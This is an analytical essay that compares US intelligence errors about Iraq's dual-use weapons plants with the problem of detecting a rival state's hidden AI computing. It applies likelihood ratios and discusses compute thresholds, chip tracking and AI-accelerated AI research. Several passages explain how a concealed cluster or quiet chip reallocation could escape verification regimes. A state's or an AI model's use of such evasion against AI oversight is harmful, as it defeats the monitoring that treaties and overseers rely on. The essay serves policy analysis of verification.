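# Judging dual-use sites: Iraq's suspected weapons plants and suspected hidden AI computing

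## Iraq's suspected weapons sites and suspected hidden AI computing

A building, machine or material is dual-use if it has both civilian uses and uses in a weapons program or another program that outsiders fear. A pesticide plant is a standard example, since some of its equipment and chemicals can also make nerve agent. Intelligence agencies that suspect a secret program seldom see it directly. They mostly see dual-use things from a distance and have to judge what those things are for.

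Before the 2003 Iraq war, US agencies had to judge whether ordinary-looking plants, trucks and purchases were part of weapons programs. They concluded that Saddam Hussein's government had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding a nuclear program. After the invasion, searchers found no stockpiles and no sign of renewed production. Official inquiries later published the agencies' reasoning in unusual detail.

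Some American policy analysts now want their government to watch for a rival's effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that reaches human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. The worrying case would be a hidden AI program, meaning a large effort whose existence, size or purpose a state conceals from other states. An assessor would have to look for one using evidence such as data centers, chip purchases and electricity use, which all have innocent explanations too. Which of the errors analysts made about Iraq's dual-use sites would recur with AI computing?

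### Iraq's real weapons and the inspections

Iraq did once have these weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led body that searched the country after the invasion, recounts the history of the chemical program in its *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004). In June 1981, during the war with Iran, Iraq's defense ministry launched an industrial-scale chemical weapons program called Project 922. West German firms supervised construction of the main site, northwest of Baghdad, under the cover of pesticide production. The program made 150 tons of mustard, a blistering agent, in 1983 and about 60 tons of the nerve agent tabun in 1984, the year Iraq became the first country to use a nerve agent on the battlefield. Iraqi forces fired or dropped more than 100,000 chemical munitions on Iranian troops and Iraq's own people. Iraq declared that it produced about 3,850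 tons of agent in total from 1981 to 1991, according to UN News' *UN releases report on Iraq's chemical weapons programme*. A biological program started later and stayed much smaller. United Nations inspectors described it, in *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq*, as the most covert of Iraq's unconventional weapons efforts.

After the 1991 Gulf War drove Iraq out of Kuwait, UN Security Council resolution 687 banned Iraq's chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range over 150 km, and the research and factories behind them. The Council also set up an inspection body, UNSCOM, to find and destroy everything banned, while the International Atomic Energy Agency handled the nuclear side. UNSCOM had unprecedented powers. Its inspectors could go anywhere in the country without notice, copy records, take samples and interview staff, according to the *Summary of the compendium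 of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC.

Iraqi officials lied to United Nations inspectors for years. According to the UN chronology of the inspections, Iraq declared in April 1991 that it had no biological weapons program, then said in August that it had done some research "for defensive military purposes". It did not admit to an offensive program until July 1995, and even then it denied having put biological agent into weapons. A month later General Hussein Kamel, who had run all the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. The government then admitted that it had put agent into weapons and handed over a mass of documents that had been kept on a chicken farm.

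Another disclosure, in March 1992, did more lasting damage. Iraq revealed 89 ballistic missiles and some chemical weapons that it had never declared, and said it had destroyed most of them on its own in the summer of 1991. This breached the resolution, and inspectors had to check Iraq's claim without any weapons to examine.

US agencies had also been badly wrong about Iraq before, when they underestimated its nuclear program. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq would probably have no nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no coordinated program. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq did have one, with several routes to enriched uranium, and had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had thought. The WMD Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the later intelligence failure, wrote in *Case Study: Iraq* (2005) that this discovery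 strongly influenced subsequent assessments. An analyst who remembered it had good reason to think that Iraq might be hiding a weapons program even when there was little sign of one.

Meanwhile, the inspections were working better than the disputes over access suggested. According to UNMOVIC, UNSCOM oversaw the destruction of the programs Iraq had declared, and its monitoring essentially kept Iraq from reviving them while inspectors were in the country. The Parliament of Australia's *The Material Balance of Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* lists 412.5 tonnes of bulk chemical agent left at the end of the Gulf War, of which UNSCOM destroyed all but 1.5 tonnes. But Iraq stopped cooperating in October 1998. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, UNSCOM withdrew its inspectors before several days of US and British air strikes that December, and they never returned. The Security Council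 created a replacement, UNMOVIC, a year later, but its inspectors did not start work in Iraq until November 2002. For almost four years, the outside world had to judge Iraq's chemical and biological plants largely from a distance.

### The October 2002 estimate and what searchers found

In September 2002 Congress asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq, the most authoritative kind of joint judgment that US intelligence agencies produce. The agencies delivered it in October, days before Congress voted to authorize war. The version now public, *Key Judgments* (2002), opens with unqualified statements such as "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". The table compares the main judgments with the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, which reported in September 2004.

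| | October 2002 estimate | Iraq Survey Group |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Iraq has resumed making mustard, sarin, cyclosarin and VX, and probably holds 100 to 500 metric tons of agent | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991; no credible sign of production afterward; a small number of old, abandoned munitions |
| Biological | Every key part of an offensive program is active, and most parts are larger than before the Gulf War; Iraq has mobile production units | No evidence of stockpiles or of mobile production units |
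| Nuclear | In the view of most agencies, Iraq restarted its program around December 1998 and will probably have a weapon within the decade | No evidence of any attempt to rebuild the program after 1991 |
| Missiles | Iraq has missiles that exceed the UN range limit | Correct |

The agencies admitted some of what they didn't know. They wrote that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programs. They also wrote that they had "little specific information" on the chemical stockpile, in the same sentence that estimated it at 100 to 500 tons. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear question because it found the evidence inadequate to show a coherent effort. It is doubtful that many of the people voting saw any of this. In *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, the fact-checker Brooks Jackson cites a press count of no more than six senators who read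 past the five-page summary, and a later survey in which 22 said they had read the whole document. Jackson suspects the second figure is inflated.

The Iraq Survey Group judged that Saddam Hussein never gave up the intention to resume chemical weapons work once UN sanctions ended, and that in 2003 Iraq could probably have produced large quantities of mustard agent within three to six months. Iraq had the motive and the capability, but no program. Dual-use sites are good evidence of capability but rather poor evidence of a program, and the agencies had inferred one from the other. When the group reviewed activity at 11 depots that had looked like the movement and storage of chemical weapons, it found other plausible explanations.

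The WMD Commission called the main assessments "all wrong" but did not fault the agencies for suspecting Iraq, given its record. It criticized them for letting a reasonable hypothesis become a presumption over time, which made analysts too ready to accept weak evidence. The Senate Intelligence Committee came to much the same view. According to the summary of its report in *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004), the committee found that analysts could reasonably infer from Iraq's dual-use purchases and incomplete accounts that it might have chemical and biological weapons, but did not know enough to write that it "has" them.

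### Data centers, AI chips and who wants them watched

A data center is a building or campus that houses large numbers of computers, along with the power supply, cooling and network links they need. Most data centers have long been used for routine work such as storing files and processing payments. Those used for AI contain AI chips, which are processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Many of these chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, a type of chip first developed for video games. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often measure a data center's capacity in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100 chips, made by the American company Nvidia, that would provide the same capacity. For example, 10,000 chips that each run half as fast as an H100 count as 5,000 H100-equivalents.

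Developers use this capacity to build AI models (training) and to run the finished models for users (inference). The same chips can do both.

Governments care about large-scale computing because advanced AI has needed so much of it. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* reports that training GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, took roughly 25,000 GPUs, and cites expert forecasts that a single leading model could need millions of chips by 2030. The China analyst Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that American data centers were reaching gigawatt scale, around the output of a large nuclear reactor, and held hundreds of thousands of AI chips each. Chan also described Chinese AI laboratories as short of computing power. Unlike research ideas, chips and power stations have to be made, sold and installed, so outsiders can try to count them.

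The United States already restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. Anthropic, an American AI developer that favors those restrictions, calls access to chips the most important ingredient for developing AI. This may be right, but *The Weakest Link*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that computing is insufficient without energy, data and talent, and that China is strong in all three. A chip count is therefore a rough guide to what a country could attempt and a much worse guide to what it is doing. Iraq's chemical industry was limited as evidence in the same way.

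The clearest call for this kind of assessment came in August 2026 from Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), he recommends that the US government develop "a technically sophisticated way to track inputs to AGI", along with performance thresholds for the most advanced systems. He also wants officials to hold a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to keep China from building AGI. The options he discusses include sabotage and, according to Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026), air strikes on data centers, so a false alarm could do great harm.

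Stokes assumes that AGI is close for the sake of the analysis, rather than arguing for it. He writes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding goal for Chinese developers that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never become one. He also allows that AGI might not arrive as a distinct, observable event, which is a problem for a plan that depends on detecting it in time.

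Others have worked on related problems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) describes a September 2025 forum at the US Capitol on what warning signs might mark a move toward more general and autonomous AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), from the research organization RAND, reports on exercises in which players and a simulated National Security Advisor work through a national security crisis over AGI.

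### The likelihood ratio

Call anything that someone offers as evidence of a hidden program a sign: a building, a truck, a purchase, a power load. There is a standard rule for how far a sign should move an assessor's opinion. It is Bayes' theorem, written in terms of odds:

**posterior odds = prior odds × P(sign if hidden program) / P(sign if ordinary use)**

The prior odds are the assessor's odds of a hidden program before considering the sign, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. Odds of 1 to 9 equal a probability of 10 percent. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the sign if there is a hidden program divided by its probability if there is none.

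Suppose an office manager suspects that a colleague is interviewing for another job, and puts the odds at 1 to 9. At noon the colleague goes out for lunch. If people go out at noon on 80 percent of days whether or not they are interviewing, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.8, or 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 9. The next day the colleague wears a suit to work. If the chance of that is 30 percent for someone who is interviewing and 3 percent for everyone else, the ratio is 10, and the odds become 10 to 9, slightly better than even.

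The lunch gives a suspicious manager no evidence that the employee is interviewing elsewhere, even though interviews do happen at lunchtime. An employee who isn't interviewing is just as likely to go to lunch, so the top and bottom of the fraction are equal and cancel, and ten more lunches would add no evidence either.

The CIA tried this method on its own analysts during the Cold War. Zlotnick, one of those analysts, explains in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* that participants assumed each hypothesis was true in turn and judged how likely the new evidence would then be. They gave no running opinion on which hypothesis was true, and a machine did the multiplying. If foreign troops are twice as likely to move to a border before a war as otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 2.

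Zlotnick also noticed that "otherwise" can mislead, because it can mean several things. Suppose a large state has been threatening a small neighbor. Troop movements are strong evidence of a coming invasion if the alternative is that nothing much is going on. But by that stage the realistic alternative is that the large state is bullying its neighbor without meaning to invade, and states do that by moving troops too. The ratio then falls to about 1, so the troop movements barely change the probability of invasion.

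Both Iraq and AI have this structure. The agencies judged in 2002 that Iraq had expanded its chemical and biological facilities under the cover of civilian production. But civilian industry had begun to recover in the mid-1990s, helped by the UN program that let Iraq sell oil for food, and a recovering industry could be expected to build new chemical plants. Such plants would be more suspicious if industry had been stagnant.

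A large purchase of AI chips looks like strong evidence of a secret program in a country with no interest in the technology, but it is much weaker evidence in a country that openly wants a big commercial AI industry. If a hidden program would certainly involve such a purchase, and an ordinary industry would make one 95 times in 100, the purchase is only about 1.05 times as likely with a hidden program as without one. An assessor who first put the chance of a hidden program at 10 percent should raise it to about 10.5 percent.

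## Deciding what would count as a hidden program

Before working out a likelihood ratio, an assessor has to define "hidden program" by saying what discovery would prove the suspicion right. The chance of seeing a particular purchase or building could be very different for a warehouse of unregistered chips than for a finished AGI. Analysts working on Iraq had a fairly easy version of this task, but it still went wrong.

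### From "could make" to "has"

In Iraq, the search was for physical objects. Resolution 687 banned chemical weapons, so a tank of sarin or a shell full of mustard agent would have proved a violation. Sometimes a chemical trace was enough. In June 1998, American tests on fragments of an Iraqi missile warhead found degraded VX, a nerve agent that Iraq denied ever putting into weapons. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, analysts thought this proved beyond doubt that Iraq had put VX into weapons before 1991.

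They had nothing comparable for the years after 1991, only a series of estimates of what Iraq could do with its factories and its precursors, the chemicals used to make agent. The table follows the commission's account of how the estimates' wording changed.

| When | Production of agent | Stocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 (CIA) | Could begin within weeks of a decision; two to three years to rebuild the old program | At least some tens of tons of hidden precursors |
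| 1998 | Could begin on a limited scale within weeks of sanctions and intrusive inspections ending | Hidden precursors and production equipment |
| 1999 | Could make another 200 tons from precursors that were unaccounted for | 10 to 100 tons of agent |
| Early to mid-2002 | Could restart within days | 10 to 100 tons of agent, perhaps with precursors for 200 more |
| October 2002 | Has restarted | 100 to 500 tons of agent, much of it added in the last year |

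The agencies had believed all along that Iraq kept some old chemical munitions. But until autumn 2002 they described production only as something Iraq could do. In 1998 they said they had no reporting to confirm that it was happening, and through 2001 they still saw no evidence that it had restarted on a large scale.

Analysts inferred the 2002 range of 100 to 500 tons without anyone having seen the agent. The bottom of the range was the maximum from the 1999 estimate, which rested on gaps in Iraq's accounts of its old program and on what Iraq could make from precursors that nobody had located. For the top, analysts considered how much agent Iraq had owned before the Gulf War and how much it could deliver. Iraq would have had to decide to turn precursors into a stockpile, and analysts more or less assumed that Saddam Hussein had made that decision.

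Analysts did have a separate argument that production had restarted, based mainly on satellite images of trucks. They reasoned that if the trucks were carrying large numbers of chemical weapons, Iraq must have been making more. The claim that much of the stockpile was new also depended on this argument, so two of the most alarming statements in the estimate relied on how analysts had interpreted the trucks.

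Estimating capacity is reasonable. A commander deciding whether to issue gas masks needs to know what the enemy could have, and should probably plan for the high end. But the agencies mistakenly reported that figure as what Iraq probably did have, and their caveats did little to correct this. In November 2002 they wrote that they had "almost no information on the size, composition, or location" of the stockpile, but in January 2003 they still repeated the estimate of 100 to 500 tons.

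An assessor who doesn't say in advance what would count as proof can nearly always find something afterward that seems to fit. The Iraq Survey Group found a few dozen banned shells in Iraq that were made before 1991. They are no evidence of renewed production or of hundreds of tons of agent, but someone determined to vindicate the estimate could still point to them.

### Why AI has no such object

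AI has no equivalent of a shell filled with mustard agent, which is itself a banned weapon. No treaty bans large-scale AI development, and owning AI chips is legal and normal. A secret effort might use chips identical to those used to answer customers' questions in the next building, or even the same chips at a different time of day.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log what all their chips do and publish the totals, so that outsiders could tell whether a promised slowdown was real. In its illustration, a company racing ahead spends 66 percent of its computing on research to make its models more capable. A company that has agreed to slow down spends 20 percent on that research and 51 percent on serving customers. The second company could go back to racing without building anything new, by giving its existing chips different work. That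 switch would leave no physical evidence comparable to the nerve agent in the pipes of a chemical plant that had switched from making pesticide.

The term "AGI" doesn't settle what would count either, because there is no agreed test for it. The definition "human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks" doesn't specify which tasks, which humans or how wide a variety. Two honest assessors could examine the same model and disagree about whether it is AGI.

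### Four possible targets

An assessor therefore has to choose a target. There are at least four candidates, and they need quite different proof.

*Undeclared chips* are the easiest to define. If an inspector finds 50,000 AI chips that the government never listed, they count. But chips can only be undeclared if there is a duty to declare them, and no international agreement yet creates one. People also hide chips for mundane reasons. A Chinese company that bought restricted American chips through a middleman would want to hide them even if it used them to run a shopping app.

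*A training run above a size limit* is closer to what people fear. To prove one, an assessor would need records showing that the chips performed more arithmetic operations in total than the limit allows. The limit also has to specify which operations count. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text (pretraining) and then train it further to do particular things well, so a developer could stay under a limit on pretraining by doing more of the training in the later stage. Big runs are also becoming more common. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, projected from past trends that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Proving that a big run took place would therefore prove a hidden program only if the state had concealed the run or its purpose.

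*AI-run AI research* means that AI systems do most of the work of building better AI systems. For many people this is the main worry, because progress could then speed up further progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". It is very hard to confirm that AI-run research is happening, even from inside.

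Anthropic has tried to define a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is met when capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, had investigated for months with deep access to the company and found that progress over the previous year had been about twice as fast as in the year before. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that investigation, thinks the threshold has already been crossed.

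The cause is harder to pin down than the speed. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the investigators say that much of the evidence they saw, and could not publish, "had multiple plausible interpretations". They attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50 percent. The argument uses a simple model of how research works:

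**software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research computing^0.45**

If AI doubles the useful labor while computing stays fixed, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. But faster researchers have more ideas to test, so the company has good reason to buy more computing for experiments. If it doubles that too, the speed of progress doubles. People with the same facts can disagree about how much of that doubling to credit to AI, and an assessor watching a rival from abroad would have far fewer facts. Anthropic now publishes figures on how much of its research AI performs and how it allocates its computing. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives as one reason that the public needs more information about what happens inside frontier AI companies.

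Most of the fear is about *a model of a given ability*. To prove that one exists, an outsider would have to either obtain the model or watch it work, and run tests with a pass mark chosen beforehand. A state could hide such a model by not releasing it, and outsiders might then see no sign of its ability until the state used it.

These targets are easy to confuse, and this is where I think the Iraq mistake would most likely happen again.

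Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assessor is 90 percent sure a rival has a large stock of undeclared chips. One such stock in five would be for a secret training effort, and one such effort in four would produce a model ahead of everyone else's. The chance of that model is then 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 4.5 percent. A briefing that moved from "they have hidden chips" to "they are building AGI in secret" would treat that 4.5 percent chance as if it were 90 percent, much as the 2002 estimate treated precursors as if they were agent.

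### Where to set a size limit

Most proposals for international AI agreements set their limits in computing because it is easier to measure than an AI system's abilities. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals, four of which would prohibit training runs above a strict limit. One sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷, a thousand times the lowest.

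An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual for training, and a large run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, finishing 10²⁴ operations in a month would take about 1,000 H100s, and 10²⁷ would take about a million. An assessor looking for the smaller run would have to find something that fits in part of an ordinary building, while the larger run would be one of the largest industrial projects in the world.

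Under an agreement like this, capacity itself can be a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any capacity big enough to break the agreement must be under control, so a large undeclared cluster would be a breach whatever it was doing. That would make the assessor's job much easier than it is without an agreement, when the same cluster shows only what its owner could do.

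Recent evidence suggests that the higher limits would miss many capable models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and Kaplan attributes much of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. A secret model as good as those would fall well below a limit of 10²⁷. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June.

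Kaplan also says that outside estimates of the computing behind Claude models have typically been too high. Such overestimates can cause false alarms. If a Chinese company released a model that outsiders thought took 10²⁷ operations, but its known chips could have managed only 10²⁶, an assessor might conclude that the company has a hidden data center, much as analysts inferred hidden stocks from gaps in Iraq's chemical accounts. But the company may just have better algorithms than the assessor assumed, and no hidden chips.

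The amount of computing can also be a poor guide to a model's ability, because developers use computing in different ways. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports figures from Kaplan's article on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. The comparison between companies is rough because they measure loss on different text.

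Computing still matters. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In a made-up example, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. So a small secret project could copy the leading companies' methods and still benefit less from them.

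A computing limit is usable, but it goes out of date. As algorithms improve, the limit has to fall to keep covering the same abilities, and each reduction brings more ordinary facilities under suspicion.

### How big a hidden program would have to be

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and track the world's chips. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. In one branch of the scenario, a hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has some 200 million at the start of 2029, about half of which go to AI research.

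The hidden project therefore has 0.25 percent of the world's computing capacity, or about half a percent of what everyone else uses for research. The AI Futures Project expects it to advance slowly because it has so little computing, which is a key driver of progress. The group says its members had different intuitions about hidden projects and remain quite uncertain.

Half a million H100-equivalents is still a lot in absolute terms. At the rate used above, they could do 10²⁶ operations in about six days and 10²⁷ in about two months. A project that size could plausibly train a model as good as many of the leading ones of 2026, if its researchers knew how. Getting ahead of everyone else would be much harder, because researchers need computing to test their ideas as well as for the final training run.

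In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking computing. Plan A would make algorithmic advances public, assuming that governments would monitor every cluster big enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less computing than people thought, smaller unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing the more dangerous abilities need. Nesov noted that the disclosure covered only "most" of Anthropic's models, and guessed that the strongest ones used more than 10²⁶ operations. By that guess, matching Anthropic's first Fable 5 model would take about 10²⁶ operations even with the latest improvements in efficiency.

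Nesov is right that the disclosure doesn't put frontier AI within reach of a small lab. But that point is less reassuring about a hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, which could do that run in a week.

The importance of a hidden project also depends on how much computing power others have. A hidden project with 100,000 GPUs would give a state little advantage in a world with hundreds of millions of them. If governments had dismantled the chip industry to stop AI development, the same project might be the most powerful in the world. An assessor therefore has to adjust the threshold as rivals' computing power and treaties change.

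Some military uses of AI need very little computing. Researchers reportedly trained one military image model on only 16 Nvidia A800s, the Chinese-market version of an older chip, with a combined capacity of about five H100s. Even the strictest proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would miss this cluster, because it would monitor only clusters with at least the capacity of 16 H100s. A search for a secret AGI effort can reasonably ignore such a model, but the assessor should not then call it a search for "military AI", because it would find almost none of it.

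For a state worried about AGI, a workable definition of a hidden program might be a concealed stock of at least 100,000 H100-equivalents used mostly for training or AI research. That is enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in a month. The assessor should give separate probabilities for whether the chips exist and how they are being used. Satellite images and sales records may reveal a good deal about whether the chips exist but almost nothing about their use.

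## Reading a building from outside: chemical plants, vaccine plants and data centers

From above, analysts could see that an Iraqi factory had been repaired and that trucks came and went, but not what was in the tanks. After the UN inspectors left, analysts had to rely on informants and what they knew of each plant's past for the rest. Four plants with some link to the old weapons programs came under suspicion. Two belonged to the Tariq Company, near Fallujah, and two made vaccines.

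### Chlorine and phenol at Fallujah II

In the late 1980s Fallujah II, a site about 65 km from Baghdad, made precursors for mustard and nerve agents and sent them to Muthanna, Iraq's main chemical weapons complex. Aircraft bombed Fallujah II during the 1991 Gulf War, and UN inspectors supervised the destruction of the remaining precursors and equipment. According to *Fallujah II / Habbaniyah II*, a guide to the site by the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq told UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspection commission, in 1994 that it wanted to reuse dual-use equipment to make civilian chemicals such as phenol.

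The rebuilt site made chlorine and phenol. Chlorine disinfects water, and Tariq sold it to local sanitation plants or turned it into water treatment chemicals, but it is also a raw material for several weapons precursors. Phenol went into a resin for making molds, though chemists can also convert it into an ingredient of the nerve agent cyclosarin. According to the Iraq Survey Group's *The Iraqi Industrial Committee*, UNSCOM distrusted the phenol plant from its opening in 1995 because it stood close to the chlorine plant and inspectors lacked details of how Iraq had modified it.

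The staff's backgrounds were further grounds for suspicion. The director of the chlorine factory had been an engineer at Muthanna, and the commercial director had run the munitions-filling station there. In March 2000, more than a year after the inspectors left, Tariq restarted production of both chemicals.

Shortly before the war, the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell (2003), told the UN Security Council that Iraq had rebuilt key parts of Tariq as part of an effort to restore facilities from its old weapons program. Powell conceded that such plants looked civilian "even to experts", but argued that Iraq had designed them to look that way. If so, their ordinary appearance was not evidence either way, and the case against Tariq had to rest on its history, its staff and the rebuilding.

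In July 2003 neither plant worked. Chlorine production had stopped months before the invasion because Tariq couldn't get the membranes it needed, and one of the membranes it had was second-hand and perforated easily. The phenol plant's temperature controls had been broken for years. A large resin factory north of Baghdad imported phenol from South Africa, with UN permission, instead of using Tariq's. The Iraq Survey Group found no sign that anyone had diverted chlorine to weapons, and concluded that Iraq could not have used Tariq to produce nerve agent at short notice.

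Tariq staff, employees of Iraq's military industry and an intelligence officer had formed a committee to hide the imports supplied by the Indian firm that was repairing the chlorine plant. If American analysts had learned of this committee before the war, they would probably have treated it as close to proof of a weapons program. But sanctions gave Iraq a reason to hide civilian imports too, and Tariq also brought in commercial pesticide under false customs declarations. The repaired chlorine plant failed to supply even its local market.

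### Castor oil at Fallujah III

From 1992 to 2002 Tariq extracted castor oil at another of its sites, Fallujah III. The crushed beans left over, called mash, contain ricin, a poison that Iraq had studied as a weapon. Iraqi officials gave inspectors several accounts of how they made the mash harmless. According to the Iraq Survey Group's *Bulk BW Agents*, UNSCOM then showed that active ricin was still easy to isolate from the mash and required the company to burn it. The mash burned in open pits for days and made a lot of smoke.

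The air strikes of December 1998 damaged the castor oil plant. After Iraq rebuilt it and resumed production, observers no longer saw the fires. In the October 2002 estimate, the agencies judged that Iraq had renovated and expanded its dual-use biological plants, including this one.

The missing smoke was a real change, and an analyst was right to ask where the mash was going, but it was weak evidence of a ricin program. Inspectors had required the burning, and after they left nobody enforced it. A company with no secret use for its mash would probably also have stopped doing such a slow, dirty job.

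There was also a more direct accusation. Farmers complained that the government had taken their land in the mid-1990s to grow castor plants, which it had reportedly hidden among other crops. In 2001, a Tariq employee told someone at the farm that the beans were for making "poisons that would kill humans".

The Iraq Survey Group found no indication that anyone had processed the mash further or moved it off the site. It also found a commercial reason for the plant's closure. In 2002 the price of castor beans rose from 60,000 to 400,000 dinars a ton (about $38 to $250), and the drug companies that might have bought the oil rejected it because Tariq's extraction method made it unfit for medicine. The unsold oil sat in barrels. Poor oil sales would have been a weaker reason to close the plant if Iraq had secretly wanted it for ricin.

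Fallujah III also handled pesticides, whose production can involve chemistry similar to that of nerve agents. But Tariq only imported finished concentrate, diluted it and repackaged it for sale. A former director had told researchers to avoid making organophosphorus compounds, the chemical family that includes nerve agents, in case this caused trouble with the UN.

Tariq also did some military work. In 2002, on a presidential order, its researchers made 1,000 liters of dyed pesticide to imitate nerve agent in military training, and they may have made a few grams of real agent to test detectors. Neither activity required an offensive program, since an army may train to defend against nerve agent even if it has none of its own.

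### Al-Dawrah and its air ducts

The Al-Dawrah plant had actually made a biological weapon. It was built to make vaccine against foot-and-mouth, a livestock disease. The plant exported the vaccine to 13 countries in the region. The Military Industrialization Commission, which ran Iraq's arms industry, took over the plant in 1990. Iraq later admitted to producing botulinum toxin there between September 1990 and January 1991.

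Iraq probably made anthrax at the plant as well. UNSCOM found anthrax bacteria on equipment there, and an assistant manager later told the Iraq Survey Group that the closed-off area had smelled of peptone, a food for growing bacteria, two or three times a week for a year. The smell, which a satellite could not have detected, went on for much longer than the declared toxin production would explain.

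The plant's most valuable feature was an air-handling system that kept germs from escaping. UNSCOM disabled it in 1996 by pouring concrete and foam into the ducts. The inspectors left their cameras in place to show whether anyone moved the remaining equipment.

When the Iraq Survey Group searched the plant, it found a storage depot for the state veterinary company, with freezers full of dead virus samples. The group had no information suggesting any weapons work there after January 1991.

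From above, a working vaccine plant would be hard to distinguish from a depot in the same building. Al-Dawrah's history made it an obvious place to restart a biological program, but the most useful fact about it was that its ducts were full of concrete. An analyst who started from the site as it was in 1990 would mainly have seen a former toxin factory that was still standing, while one who started from the 1996 inspection records would have known to check whether Iraq had replaced the air system.

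### Amiriyah, a vaccine institute with a thin record

The Amiriyah Serum and Vaccine Institute made small quantities of vaccines and diagnostic kits for human use. In October 1980, a month after the war with Iran began, it asked the World Health Organization for material to make more smallpox vaccine. The organization refused because smallpox had been eradicated. Iraq's health ministry ordered production anyway, and the institute made 3.5 million doses. Its director later suggested that the vaccine was meant to protect against an Iranian attack. The Iraq Survey Group noted that Iraq could also have been preparing to use smallpox itself.

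The institute's other link to weapons was through people. A former intelligence officer said someone connected with the institute had helped Iraq's biological weapons team in 1989 and 1990, and that the team's leader had often visited. The officer could not say what research they did.

Before the war, the US agencies counted Amiriyah among the dual-use plants that Iraq had improved. The searchers found equipment for storing vaccines and checking their quality, but very little for making them. Samples from the site tested negative for biological agents. The institute had never had the safety equipment or the skills to work with dangerous germs, and sanctions had made even basic research difficult. The group thought the institute had probably not been involved in anything suspicious, except possibly by providing cold storage.

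### Rebuilding a plant and rebuilding a program

The analysts had good reason to distrust a civilian label. Before the Gulf War, Iraq made most of its biological agent at the Al Hakam plant. Afterward the plant switched to making biological pesticides and animal feed protein, which Iraq had chosen as a cover for the earlier work, and inspectors needed years to establish what the plant had been. Anyone who remembered Al Hakam would think it more likely that another civilian plant was hiding something.

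Analysts went wrong at the next step, when they treated repairs at a former weapons site as a revival of the weapons program. Iraq would have needed to repair Fallujah II to make nerve agent, but it also needed chlorine for civilian uses. According to the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD*, a national chlorine shortage was holding back plastics production, and Iraq had to import chlorine gas from China. The repairs also fit the wider recovery of Iraqi industry. In 1998 one state company began repairing another chlorine plant, and a second company set up a new one to purify water. Between 1998 and 2003 Iraq also tripled its capacity to make nitric acid, an industrial chemical used in explosives.

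As an invented example, suppose an analyst gives a 20 percent chance that Fallujah II is part of a secret program, mainly because of the plant's past. If Iraq would be 90 percent likely to rebuild the plant with a program and 80 percent likely without one, the likelihood ratio is 1.125. Seeing the plant rebuilt would then raise the analyst's probability to 22 percent.

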